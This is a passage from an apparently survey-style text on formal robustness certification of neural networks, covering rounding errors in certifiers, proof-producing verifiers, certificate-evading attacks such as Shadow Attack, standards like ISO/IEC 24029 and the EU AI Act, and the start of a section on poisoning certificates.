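Rounding errors affect CIFAR-10 by far the most because they grow with the length of the input vector, and CIFAR-10 inputs are long compared with the small epsilon used for them. Network size isn't the cause, since the EMNIST network has the same design.

The new certifier takes a few milliseconds per input and calculates the CIFAR-10 norms in under 20 seconds. It rejected every known false certificate and approved none on the three sabotaged networks. It also approves none in 16-bit arithmetic, because the allowances are too large. A proof assistant has checked the theory but not the Python program that applies it, so a bug like those in Leino and colleagues' code remains possible.

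Most other verifiers, including alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT, still assume exact arithmetic. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 verification competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

### Tests with known answers

A verifier's mistakes are hard to spot because nobody knows the right answer to most verification problems. Two groups of problems in the competition were designed so that the right answers are known.

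SoundnessBench contains networks with planted counterexamples. The networks are trained to misclassify a chosen altered input inside the ball and to resist standard attacks, which makes that input hard to find. It needs to be hard to find because most verifiers run an attack first, and an easy counterexample would end the search before the code that constructs proofs had run. A verifier that reports a proof for a problem with a planted counterexample is certainly wrong. The 2026 edition had 60 SoundnessBench instances on two networks.

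SAT ReLU is the competition's set of 100 logic puzzles encoded as networks. Any solution to a puzzle is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds. For instance, a puzzle that requires both "p" and "not p" has no solution, so the correct answer is a proof. The set can therefore reveal false counterexamples as well as false proofs.

On the remaining problems, the organisers compare the verifiers' answers. If one verifier reports a proof and another reports a violation, the second must supply a valid counterexample, or the organisers accept the proof. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so guessing raises a verifier's expected score only if it is right more than 93.75 percent of the time. SobolBox, which finished twelfth of 13, guesses by reporting a proof when its samples and optimisation runs find no violation. Its developer calls this "high-confidence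 but unsound".

Rounding also makes counterexamples harder to check. Earlier editions accepted inputs that broke the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. In the small network, the origin is robust at epsilon = 0.49999, but (0.50001, 0) is an adversarial example just outside that ball. With a tolerance of 0.0001, one verifier could submit this point as a counterexample while another submitted a correct proof of robustness, and both would count as right.

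Ladner and colleagues describe the stricter rule for 2026. The input must obey the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it themselves, with a fixed version of the software on an ordinary processor. If the network's outputs violate the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and overrules any proof. If they fall short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the verifier still gets its points, but the result can't be used against a competitor. The organisers call this a compromise, because their reference run is also subject to rounding.

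They recorded 955 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT and 1 for alpha-beta-CROWN. These totals include both false proofs and cases where a verifier correctly detected a violation but wrote out an invalid counterexample. Agate's developer, David Shriver, attributes part of its result to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared counterexamples for output, which he has since fixed.

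A false proof goes unnoticed in this system if no competitor finds a counterexample, and several verifiers that share a method or a software library may make the same mistake. SoundnessBench and SAT ReLU contain problems with known answers, but they use only fully connected and convolutional layers with ReLU, so they would not reveal a bug in how a verifier handles attention layers. Tests with known answers also cannot reveal a faulty argument that reaches a true conclusion. One entrant, ACT, also runs the network on sample inputs and checks that every value lies within the bounds it has computed, which catches a bound that is badly wrong but can miss one that fails only at rare inputs. To establish that a particular answer is right, the verifier has to record its proof in a log that a separate program can check.

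## Proofs that a second program can check, from 2022

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it once. If a verifier reports that no counterexample exists, the user has no such check and has to trust the verifier. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), Isac, Barrett and colleagues modified a verifier so that it also produces a proof of that result, which a much simpler program can check.

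A counterexample is a single input, so it is always short, but a proof that none exists can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. If a method always kept these proofs short, NP would equal coNP, which most computer scientists think is false.

### A tree of cases with a contradiction at every leaf

The proof is a tree that records how the verifier split uncertain ReLUs into "on" and "off" cases during its search. Each leaf, where the splitting stops, stores a list of numbers called a Farkas vector, which shows that the linear constraints in that case contradict one another.

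The small network at the origin needs three leaves for epsilon = 0.4. Suppose there were a counterexample. Then x1 and x2 would lie between -0.4 and 0.4, and class B's score, here called s, would be at least 1. Let h1 and h2 be the values that enter the two ReLUs, and a1 and a2 the values that leave them. The network's equations are:

1. x1 + x2 - h1 = 0
2. x1 - x2 - h2 = 0
3. h1 - a1 = 0, if the first ReLU is on
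4. h2 - a2 = 0, if the second ReLU is on
5. a1 + a2 - s = 0

If both ReLUs are on, adding all five equations gives 2·x1 - s = 0. But x1 is at most 0.4 and s is at least 1, so the left-hand side is at most -0.2 and can't be zero. The Farkas vector for this leaf lists the multiplier for each equation, so it is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). The other leaves work the same way, with a multiplier of 0 for any equation they don't use.

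| Case | Farkas vector | Left-hand side of the sum | Its largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both on | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | 2·x1 - s | 0.8 - 1 = -0.2 |
| First on, second off | (1, 0, 1, 0, 1) | x1 + x2 + a2 - s | 0.8 + 0 - 1 = -0.2 |
| First off | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | a1 + a2 - s | 0 + 0.8 - 1 = -0.2 |

By Farkas' lemma, a set of linear equations with bounds on the variables has either a solution or a vector of this kind, never both. At epsilon = 0.6, the input (0.6, 0) satisfies all five equations with s = 1.2, so no vector can rule out the case with both ReLUs on. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the test for constraints written as inequalities, A·z ≤ b. The multipliers must be non-negative, cancel every variable and leave a negative number on the right, so that the constraints would imply that zero is less than or equal to a negative number.

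The lists p_i in Wong and Kolter's dual bound J are also multipliers for the network's equations, but they are used to bound the margin over the whole ball rather than to rule out one case.

The last row of the table also needs the bound a2 ≤ 0.8. This follows from the rule that if a ReLU's input can't exceed 0.8, neither can its output. The linear equations alone don't imply it, because the verifier hasn't split the second ReLU. The proof records such a step as a lemma, together with the rule and a Farkas vector for the bound it started from, here h2 ≤ 0.8.

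A verifier based on the simplex method can produce these vectors as it runs, because the method adds multiples of equations to one another and the verifier only has to record the multiples. The verifier may tighten the variables' bounds thousands of times. To save memory, Isac and colleagues store only two vectors per variable, one that justifies its current lower bound and one that justifies its current upper bound.

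The checker then goes through the tree:

1. Confirm that the root matches the network and the property.
2. At each split, confirm that the branches cover both the "on" and the "off" case of a ReLU.
3. Confirm that each lemma uses a rule from a list agreed in advance.
4. At each leaf, combine the equations using the Farkas vector and confirm that the result can't be zero.

It never has to search or divide, which makes it both simpler than the verifier and less prone to rounding errors.

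### Proofs for a collision-avoidance system

Isac and colleagues added proof production to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and tested it on the ACAS Xu networks. Marabou found no counterexample for 113 of 180 queries. The proofs had 1.46 million leaves in total, about 13,000 per query. The checker rejected 77 leaves across 16 queries. The researchers passed these to cvc5, a logic solver with more reliable arithmetic, which confirmed that all 77 cases were impossible, taking under 20 seconds for each. Marabou's answers were therefore right even though some of its vectors were wrong, probably because of rounding.

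Producing the proofs added an average of 5.7 percent to the running time, and checking them was 66.5 percent faster than solving the queries. The true overhead is probably higher, because the researchers had to switch off several of Marabou's techniques for tightening bounds that could not yet produce proofs.

Many of the recorded lemmas play no part in the final contradictions. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes a way to find and remove them. The best version made proofs 37 to 82 percent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 percent, but it added 7 to 20 percent to the running time.

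The checker can also contain mistakes. Marabou's first checker was an ordinary C++ program, so Desmartin, Isac and colleagues wrote another in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and used the prover to show that the new checker is correct (*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, 2024). *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proposes storing the multipliers as exact fractions, so that the checker makes no rounding errors and nobody has to trust the solver that found them.

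Bounds calculated without splitting can come with proofs too. In *TorchLean* (2026), an outside program computes interval or CROWN bounds, which are then checked by a program written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The checker confirms that each neuron's bounds follow from those before it, then checks the margin. The outside program can use any slope between 0 and 1 for CROWN's lower line, because every slope in that range gives a valid bound.

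### Storing only the splits

Most leading verifiers use branch and bound but not the simplex method, so they don't produce Farkas vectors as a by-product. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer introduced a format that leaves the vectors out in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025). A proof in this format only lists the cases at the leaves. For the small network at epsilon = 0.4, it would contain three:

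- h1 < 0
- h1 ≥ 0 and h2 < 0
- h1 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ 0

The checker confirms that the cases form a complete tree. It then writes each case as a mixed-integer program, in the form that Tjeng and colleagues used, and runs the commercial solver Gurobi to search for a counterexample. If Gurobi determines that no case contains a counterexample, the checker accepts the proof.

Duong and colleagues adapted two verifiers, alpha-beta-CROWN and NeuralSAT, to produce these proofs. They tested 25 robustness properties on each of 16 networks, which had 27,000 to 1.7 million weights and up to 3,920 neurons. Each problem had a limit of 1,000 seconds for verification, proof production and checking together. NeuralSAT and the new checker completed 363 of the 400 problems, while Marabou and its own checker completed 70. On the 200 problems with convolutional networks, the two pairs completed 177 and 1, respectively.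 Because the time limit includes verification, these results depend on the speed of the verifiers as well as the checkers.

The proofs were short, averaging 95 cases for NeuralSAT and 230 for alpha-beta-CROWN, although NeuralSAT's cases were harder, with an average of 601 uncertain ReLUs against 414. The checker saves time by working back up the tree. After ruling out a case, it tries the larger case it was split from, and if Gurobi can rule that out directly, the checker skips the other branch. Together with a technique for identifying ReLUs that are always on or always off, this raised the number of problems solved by 46 percent.

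The checker has about 800 lines of code, compared with 20,000 or more for a leading verifier, but it relies on Gurobi, a large floating-point solver. Duong and colleagues suggest using several solvers as a safeguard, but the backdoor built by Zombori and colleagues went undetected by all three solvers they tried.

They also ran an automated analysis on a simplified version of the checker's code, about 100 lines long, with a stand-in for Gurobi. The analysis confirmed the expected behaviour on 58 paths through the program before running out of time. This is useful testing, but much weaker evidence than the proof of the Imandra checker.

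### Proofs about a smaller network

Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose shortening proofs by first shrinking the network. They use CORA, a verification toolbox that merges neurons with similar ranges and replaces their contribution to the next layer with an interval. For each input, the smaller network produces a range of outputs that always includes the original network's output.

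In the small network at epsilon = 0.2, for example, ReLU(x1 - x2) lies between 0 and 0.4. Without that neuron, B's score is ReLU(x1 + x2) plus an unknown number between 0 and 0.4. It is at most 0.8, so the origin is robust. A complete proof has two parts:

- the interval covers everything that the removed neuron could contribute;
- the smaller network has no counterexample.

At epsilon = 0.3, the unknown number can be as large as 0.6. The smaller network then appears to have a counterexample at (0.3, 0.3), where B could score 1.2. B scores only 0.6 there in the original network, so the program has to restore the neuron and try again.

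The checker can confirm the first part from the weights and ranges, without working out which neurons to merge. An existing verifier such as Marabou can produce the second part. Elboher and colleagues have set out the rules for such proofs but not yet implemented them, so nobody knows how much shorter the proofs would be or how long they would take to check.

Few verifiers produce proofs, because large proofs take up memory and developers have to switch off any optimisation that the proof format doesn't support. In the verification competition, a verifier can earn points for reporting that a property holds without submitting a proof. The organisers' longer-term goal is to make proofs mandatory.

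### Verifying the certifier itself

If the certifier is short enough, its developers can instead prove once that the program is correct, so that individual answers don't need proofs. Tobler and colleagues chose a Lipschitz certifier for this reason, since verifying a program takes about ten times as much work as writing it. They wrote the certifier in Dafny, whose compiler checked two main claims:

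- the Lipschitz constants that the program calculates are never below the true values;
- if the program issues a certificate for a list of scores, every input that produces those scores keeps its class throughout the l2 ball of radius epsilon.

The proof takes three facts as axioms: the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the fact that multiplying a matrix by its transpose squares its spectral norm, and the fact that this norm is never larger than the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. All three are textbook results, so the main risk is a mistake in writing them down.

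The two facts about norms also explain how the program approaches the true norm from above. It repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, which squares the norm each time. It then takes the square root of the sum of squared entries, followed by one more square root for each multiplication. For the first layer of the small network, whose norm is √2 or about 1.414, the estimates are 2, 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48. Stopping early makes the certified radius smaller, but it remains safe because the estimate is never below the true norm.

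The claims rule out both bugs in Leino and colleagues' certifier. The first bug made its Lipschitz constants too small. The program added a billionth to a vector's length at every step of its norm calculation to avoid dividing by zero, which made the constant about 6 percent too low for a layer with a single weight of 0.00001. The second bug let inputs with tied top scores pass. When the program looked for rivals to the winning class, it excluded every class with the same score instead of only the winner.

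Checking one output takes about 8 milliseconds, whatever the size of the network. On a laptop, calculating the constants took 17 minutes for the MNIST network, 20 minutes for Fashion MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10. The verified program certified almost as many inputs as the earlier program. On MNIST at an l2 distance of 0.3, it certified 95.74 percent of test images, and the earlier program certified 95.76 percent. The difference was at most 0.3 percentage points on the other two sets.

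The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks whose layers add no constants. It can't handle even the small network, because class A's score is a constant. Tobler and colleagues say the proof should be easy to extend to added constants, but convolutional layers would take more work.

Developers of larger verifiers can start by proving the most important part correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this for VeRAPAk, a verifier that divides a problem into parts and passes them to interchangeable routines. The paper proves that the central engine always finishes and has the correct structure. The routines themselves remain unverified, so one of them could still return a false answer.

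### What still has to be trusted

A valid proof doesn't establish robustness if the query is wrong. Competition specifications describe the counterexample that the verifier should look for, so a robustness query for a ten-class network has to include all nine rival classes. If the query leaves one out, the proof can be valid even though the network outputs that class for some input in the ball.

Programs can also read the same specification differently. Ladner and colleagues report that the first version of VNN-LIB, the competition's specification language, had no well-defined syntax. Each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers differed in subtle ways. Version 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and ready-made parsers. Even with a clear specification, a verifier may change the problem before it starts recording a proof. In Isac and colleagues' experiments, Marabou simplified each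 query first, and the proofs did not cover that step.

The proof also has to be about the network in use. Duong and colleagues' format doesn't include the weights, so the checker reads them from a separate file. If a developer later retrains or compresses the network, the old proof no longer applies. A cryptographic fingerprint of the file can show that a device has the same weights, but not that it scales its camera images the way the certifier did.

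A checked proof can also fail to account for rounding in floating-point arithmetic. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* showed that the Dafny certifier issued false certificates for this reason. The Farkas proofs for Marabou have the same limitation, since their equations describe a network computed in exact arithmetic.

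## What a certificate means to attackers, defenders and regulators

Bugs in the certifier or rounding errors can make a certificate false. If the certificate is true, the network's decision is constant throughout the epsilon ball, so no attack that stays in the ball can change it, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Whether this makes a system secure depends on whether attackers stay in the ball and whether the constant decision is correct.

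### The case for a guarantee

Early defences against adversarial examples rarely lasted. When researchers trained networks to resist single-step attacks, attackers moved on to multi-step ones (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, *Position*, 2025). Defensive distillation, which trains a network on the class probabilities of another, also failed against new attacks. The attacker has the advantage because one method that the defence doesn't cover is enough. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) calls this contest an "arms race" and gives it as the reason researchers turned to mathematical proof.

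If an image has a sound certificate at epsilon = 2/255, no change within that radius alters the model's decision, so a better search algorithm won't help an attacker find one. The attacker has to make a larger change, use a kind of change that the norm measures badly, or attack another part of the system.

### Inputs that an attacker may already have altered

A deployed program has to certify the input it receives, which may already be an adversarial example. As the first section explained, a certificate on the received input also covers the original if the attacker's change was no larger than epsilon. Zargarbashi and colleagues add that for some other kinds of change, the defender has to certify against the reverse change. If an attacker can insert words into a text, for example, the certificate on the received text has to cover deletions.

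In the small network from the first section, suppose the original input is (0.7, 0), which the network correctly assigns to class B. An attacker moves it to (0.2, 0), where the network predicts A. Every input less than 0.3 from the new point also gets A, so a certificate for the new point at epsilon = 0.25 is true, even though that point is an adversarial example. The certificate rules out only attacks that changed the decision by moving the input 0.25 or less, and this attacker moved it 0.5.

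If a defender accepts only inputs certified at epsilon, an attacker must change an input by more than epsilon to alter the decision. Every point within epsilon of an accepted input gets the same class, so an original input that was classified differently must lie farther away. This helps the defender but doesn't detect tampering, because small changes that leave the decision alone can still pass, as can large changes that alter it.

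Cullen and colleagues state as a theorem that both correct and incorrect predictions can be certified, so a certificate doesn't show whether the input has been attacked. Their example is a classifier that returns the same class with probability 0.75 whatever the input. With two classes, randomized smoothing gives every input a certified radius of 0.67σ. These certificates are all true, but they are useless because the prediction doesn't depend on the input.

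A defender can act on a certificate if the attacker can't change the input by more than epsilon, because the decision then stays constant. A missing certificate is ambiguous, because loose bounds can fail to certify a robust input. Some researchers accept the first point but still conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a defender can act on, which seems too strong.

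### Large changes that earn certificates

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, looked for images that seem natural, get the wrong class and still receive a certificate. Their method, Shadow Attack, doesn't put a fixed limit on the size of the change. Instead, it penalises three things that would make the change noticeable:

- abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels;
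- a large average change in any colour channel;
- different changes to red, green and blue at the same pixel.

The attack produces a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas, which can have a large l2 norm without looking strange. To obtain a certificate from a smoothed classifier, the attack also has to get the classifier to assign the noisy copies of the image to the same wrong class. It draws 400 noisy copies and adjusts the image over 300 steps to make the chosen wrong class more likely. The table compares the average certified l2 radii of the original and altered images.

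| Test set | Noise level σ | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the altered images had larger radii on average than the originals at every noise level, so a defender who treated the radius as a confidence score would trust the altered images more. The results were weaker on ImageNet, where the altered images had clearly smaller radii at the two higher noise levels, although Ghiasi and colleagues describe the radii as larger on average. They tried only ten target classes on ImageNet to save computation, which may explain part of the difference.

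They also attacked CIFAR-10 networks trained with a combination of interval and CROWN bounds. For the larger networks at epsilon = 8/255, an average of 33 percent of altered images received a certificate for the wrong class, while 29 percent of the original images received one for the right class. At 2/255, the figures were 50 and 46 percent.

Ghiasi and colleagues emphasise that all these certificates are true, because the changes are larger than the certified ball. But a true certificate does not imply that the label is right. Their evidence that the changes look natural is a set of example pictures, including a black swan that the classifier labels as a hook, rather than a test with human viewers.

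### Balls that contain another class

Shadow Attack works because the ball is too small to include everything that looks like the original. A ball can also be so large that it includes images of something else. A classifier that gives the same answer throughout such a ball is wrong about some of the images in it.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested whether small changes to MNIST images could make people see a different digit. For each of 100 images, a program looked for the nearest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and used it as a guide for changing each pixel of the original by at most epsilon (an l-infinity limit). One of the researchers also edited 50 images by hand within the same limit. Forty people then labelled the results, and an attack counted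 as successful if at least 70 percent of viewers agreed on a new digit.

| Epsilon | Successful, automated | Successful, edited by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

They ran these images through a network with a certified accuracy of 87 percent at epsilon = 0.4. On the images generated automatically for that epsilon, the network kept the original label 96 percent of the time but agreed with the human viewers only 63 percent of the time. On the images edited by hand, it agreed with them 12 percent of the time. The proof behind the 87 percent is correct, but certified accuracy assumes that the right answer stays the same throughout the ball, and in these tests it often changed.

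Networks trained for robustness did worse on these images than ordinary networks. Among the automated images at epsilon = 0.3 that had changed people's answers, an ordinary network gave the new answer for 33 percent, and a network adversarially trained at that epsilon gave it for none. Such a network can still score well on the test set because MNIST digits are clean and centred, so features that don't define a digit can help to predict it. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good predictor of an 8, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel.

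A better distance would solve the problem only if it placed every image of the same class closer to the original than any image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone who had it could classify an image by finding its nearest labelled example. They also show a photograph in which a pineapple replaces a goldfinch. The change has an l2 length of 19, and random noise of the same length is imperceptible.

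For photographs, this is mostly a future problem. The ImageNet certificates described earlier reach l2 radii of about 3, well short of 19. Researchers usually certify CIFAR-10 networks at l-infinity distances of 2/255 or 8/255, while Tramèr and colleagues cite examples between 16/255 and 32/255 of changes that alter what people see. However, they warn that even a small l2 change can hide a small object. On MNIST, adversarial training with epsilon below 0.1 already made networks more vulnerable to these attacks than ordinary networks.

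The same ambiguity can make a network look less robust than it is. A verifier reports a counterexample when it finds an input in the ball that the network classifies differently, even if the new class is reasonable. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often this happens with alpha-beta-CROWN. It uses a group of other classifiers in place of a human expert, and accepts a label if about 30 percent of the group chose it. By this test, 190 of 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7 percent) and 75 of 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4 percent) were false positives. The paper's summary instead gives 6.9 and 1.95 percent, which match the counts for one MNIST network and one CIFAR-10 network.

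A manual check of those two networks gave higher shares. They were 79 of 695 (11 percent) for MNIST and 35 of 615 (6 percent) for CIFAR-10, so most counterexamples were real errors.

Afzal and colleagues also tried a looser property, which lets the network choose any label that the group accepts for the original image. On the MNIST network they had checked by hand, this raised the number of images proved robust at epsilon = 0.03 from 294 to only 307. But it also lets an attacker switch the decision between two accepted labels.

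### How to choose epsilon

These results suggest that epsilon should be large enough to include the changes an attacker can make and small enough that the right answer stays the same. Both limits vary between inputs, and there may be no value that satisfies both.

The range of pixel values limits the radius at which certificates can be useful. If values range from 0 to 1, an l-infinity change of 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. A classifier assigns that grey picture only one class, so it can have certificates at this radius only for that class. On a test set with ten equally common classes, certified accuracy could not exceed 10 percent.

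Researchers often use standard radii such as 8/255 so that they can compare results. Cullen and colleagues note that a radius such as 2 means little by itself. Depending on the data set, all of the other clean inputs might lie within that distance, or none of them. A developer could put the radius in context by measuring the distances between inputs of different classes.

A certificate's norm matters as much as its size. At the input (-1, 0) in the small network, the true l2 distance to the boundary is 1.41, so an l2 certificate of 1.4 is true. But an l-infinity change just over 1 can alter the decision by moving the input diagonally past (0, 1). Conversely, an l-infinity certificate at 8/255 doesn't cover a change of 9/255 to a single colour value. An attacker can choose whichever kind of change the certificate covers worst, and Cullen and colleagues note that ordinary certificates are unlikely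 to cover rotations and shifts.

One reply to such objections is to design certificates around what real attackers want. Pfrommer (2023), in *Asymmetric certified robustness via feature-convex neural networks*, observes that a spammer wants a filter to accept spam as harmless, and never the reverse. The filter therefore needs certificates only for messages it labels as spam. The same applies to malware and fraud detection.

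This makes a simpler calculation possible. If a score g is convex, its graph never falls below any of its tangent planes. An input with a positive score keeps its class within a distance of

g(x) / |gradient of g at x|,

where the norm used for the gradient depends on the norm used for the change. Pfrommer puts another function with a known Lipschitz constant in front of g, to allow more complicated boundaries, and divides the radius by that constant. A certificate takes one forward and one backward pass, or a few milliseconds.

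In the small network, B's score minus A's is convex. At (0.7, 0.1) this difference is 0.4 and its slope is 2, so the certified radius is 0.2, which is the exact distance to the boundary in both l2 and l-infinity. The calculation can't certify inputs in class A, because a tangent plane bounds a convex function only from below. A one-sided certificate suits spam filtering, where the attacker only wants spam to pass as legitimate mail, but it covers only changes within a limited distance, and a spammer can rewrite a message completely.

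### Certificates that guide an attacker

A certificate also tells an attacker where not to search. Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Et Tu Certifications*, use this to find smaller adversarial examples. Their attack has two stages:

1. While the current input still has the original class, jump just beyond its certified radius, because no adversarial example lies within it.
2. After reaching an adversarial example, use its own certified radius to move back towards the original. Any step shorter than this radius keeps the wrong class.

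For example, an attacker on the small network starts at the origin and reaches (0.7, 0.1), which the network assigns to class B. This point is at an l2 distance of 0.71 from the origin. If the program certifies a radius of 0.15 there, the attacker can move 0.15 towards the origin without checking the class again. The new adversarial example is 0.56 from the origin.

The table compares this attack with projected gradient descent (PGD) on smoothed classifiers with σ = 0.5. The median sizes include only successful attacks.

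| Test set | Success, with certificates | Success, PGD | Median l2 size, with certificates | Median l2 size, PGD | Seconds, with certificates | Seconds, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90% | 91% | 2.02 | 2.17 | 0.34 | 2.04 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 2.17 |
| ImageNet | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 | 4.49 | 51.46 |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, where the success rates were almost equal, using certificates reduced the median perturbation size by 7 and 10 percent, respectively, and made the attack four to six times faster. The measured reduction on ImageNet was much larger, but the attack that used certificates failed on more images there. If those images were harder to attack, excluding them would lower its median.

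Cullen and colleagues recommend that a service release only the predicted class. Hiding the radius is not enough, because anyone who knows the class probabilities and σ can calculate it. They left testing this remedy to later work.

The attack doesn't break any certificate, since every example it finds lies outside the certified radius of the original input. Keeping the radii secret can't stop an attacker who has the network's weights, because that attacker can run the certifier. It could help against an attacker who only has remote access, though it makes independent checking harder. A customer who wants to check a proof, as in the previous section, needs the network and the certified property. A developer could disclose these to an auditor without publishing a radius for every input users submit.

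### Does a certificate provide security?

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. They worry mainly about how people interpret words such as "guarantee". A manager who believes a network is certified against adversarial examples may see no need for monitoring or other safeguards. An attacker could then succeed in ways the certificate doesn't cover, such as stealing the model or exploiting a backdoor planted during training.

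The paper considers two replies to its argument. The first is that partial protection is still better than none, which the paper accepts, though it argues that false confidence could outweigh the benefit. The second is that certificates are still a research topic for specialists, who know their limits. The paper answers that non-specialists will eventually rely on the results, so researchers should describe the limits now. Both answers depend on how users behave, which the paper doesn't measure. The argument is therefore a good reason to state the norm, the epsilon and the meaning of a certificate, but it doesn't establish that certified systems are less secure in practice.

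*When Certificates Fail* (Bindra, 2026), a study of brain-signal decoders, illustrates the risk of loose wording. It reports that accuracy fell by 25.7 percent under attack while a "Lipschitz-style certificate" remained valid for all nine people tested. The check only confirmed that the network's output moved by no more than the Lipschitz constant times epsilon. A valid Lipschitz constant always passes this check, however vulnerable the classifier is. The check did not test whether the margin exceeded the possible movement, which a robustness certificate also requires.

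Cullen and colleagues suggest treating certificates as one part of risk management, alongside automatic screening and human review. They also call for comparisons of how much computation and memory methods use and how they perform on realistic data. The verification competition provides some of these comparisons for verifiers, but it doesn't compare them with randomized smoothing or Lipschitz networks.

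### What standards and regulators ask for

International standards, European aviation guidance and the EU AI Act all ask developers to address robustness. None of them makes a robustness certificate compulsory.

ISO/IEC 24029 is a series on the robustness of neural networks from two international standards bodies. Its first part, an overview published as a technical report (ISO/IEC, 2021), divides the available methods into three groups: statistical measurements on test data, formal proofs, and empirical methods such as field trials. Developers are to state their robustness goals before they plan any tests. The report does not prescribe these goals, because organisations and situations differ. Developers are also expected to combine methods, since each covers only some aspects of robustness.

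The second part, which ISO/IEC (2023) published as a full standard, covers formal methods. It has two requirements that bear directly on certificates:

- the developer must define the domain, meaning the set of possible inputs, by clear attributes;
- to prove that a network still performs well on noisy inputs, the developer must state a stability property.

The property can be a yes-or-no question about a threshold, which corresponds to a certificate at a fixed epsilon, or a search for the largest stable domain, which corresponds to a certified radius. The standard also states that a local guarantee applies only to the sample tested, not to the rest of the data set. ISO/IEC standards are voluntary, so these requirements bind only developers who choose to follow the standard or whose contracts or regulators require it.

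*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) summarises more demanding guidance for aviation, from a concept paper by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). Developers have to provide evidence that a network is stable and robust across all the conditions it is meant to operate in, including rare ones. Statistical testing alone is not enough, because no finite test set can cover every input. Certificates around a sample of inputs would leave gaps for the same reason.

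EASA also examined formal methods with the equipment maker Collins Aerospace in their 2023 report, *Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance*. The case study was a network that estimates the remaining life of a bearing. Its output is a number, so robustness means that a small change in the sensor data can only change the estimate by a limited amount. Another property was that stronger signs of wear must not lengthen the estimate. The report treats formal methods as a possible way to meet some of EASA's objectives, and applicants may use other evidence.

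Christensen and colleagues describe an alternative for collision avoidance, where a large table already lists the correct manoeuvre for every point on a grid. A program compares the network with the table at every point and stores the disagreements in a smaller table, which overrides the network during flight. In the best designs, the network was right on at least 97 percent of the entries. The combined system is correct at every grid point, whereas a robustness certificate would establish only that a decision is stable. The check doesn't cover inputs between grid points, but an earlier version did, using verifiers to check 304,000 continuous boxes. Both approaches need a complete list of right answers, which nobody has for photographs.

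Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names adversarial examples and calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and respond to them. It doesn't require formal proof or specify a norm, an epsilon or a minimum certified accuracy. A developer could offer certificates as evidence, but could also rely on attack tests, adversarial training and monitoring.

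Technical standards could make these duties more specific. Under the Act, a system that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, once the European Commission has published a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, worked with ISO/IEC on the formal-methods standard, but that cooperation alone doesn't give the standard this legal effect.

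## Certificates for tampered training data and for text

The certificates described so far cover small changes to a trained network's numerical input. An attacker can also tamper with the training data or change the words of a text. For these attacks, a program can still compute an indicator and compare it with a threshold, but it needs a new definition of a permitted change and sometimes a new statement to prove.

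Poisoning means tampering with a network's training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker changes both the training data and the later input, for instance by training the network to react to a hidden pattern and then adding that pattern to an image. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) described poisoning certificates that use a network's internal workings as an unsolved problem. One altered training image can change the weights at every later training step, and those weights affect every prediction.

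### Barrier functions for training

Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, treat training as a dynamical system, meaning a rule that turns the current state into the next one. The state is the list of the network's weights, θ, and each training step computes

next θ = f(θ, training data).

The attacker may change any number of training images, each by at most δ in a stated norm, but not their labels. The certified radius is the largest δ for which the method can guarantee that test accuracy falls by no more than a chosen amount. The guarantee covers accuracy over the whole test set, so individual decisions may still change.

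Call the weights unsafe if accuracy has fallen too far. A barrier function B assigns a number to every possible list of weights. It has to meet three conditions for every permitted change to the data:

- B is at most zero for all starting weights;
- B is positive for all unsafe weights;
- if B is at most zero before a training step, it is still at most zero afterwards.

Training then starts on the safe side of zero and can never cross over.

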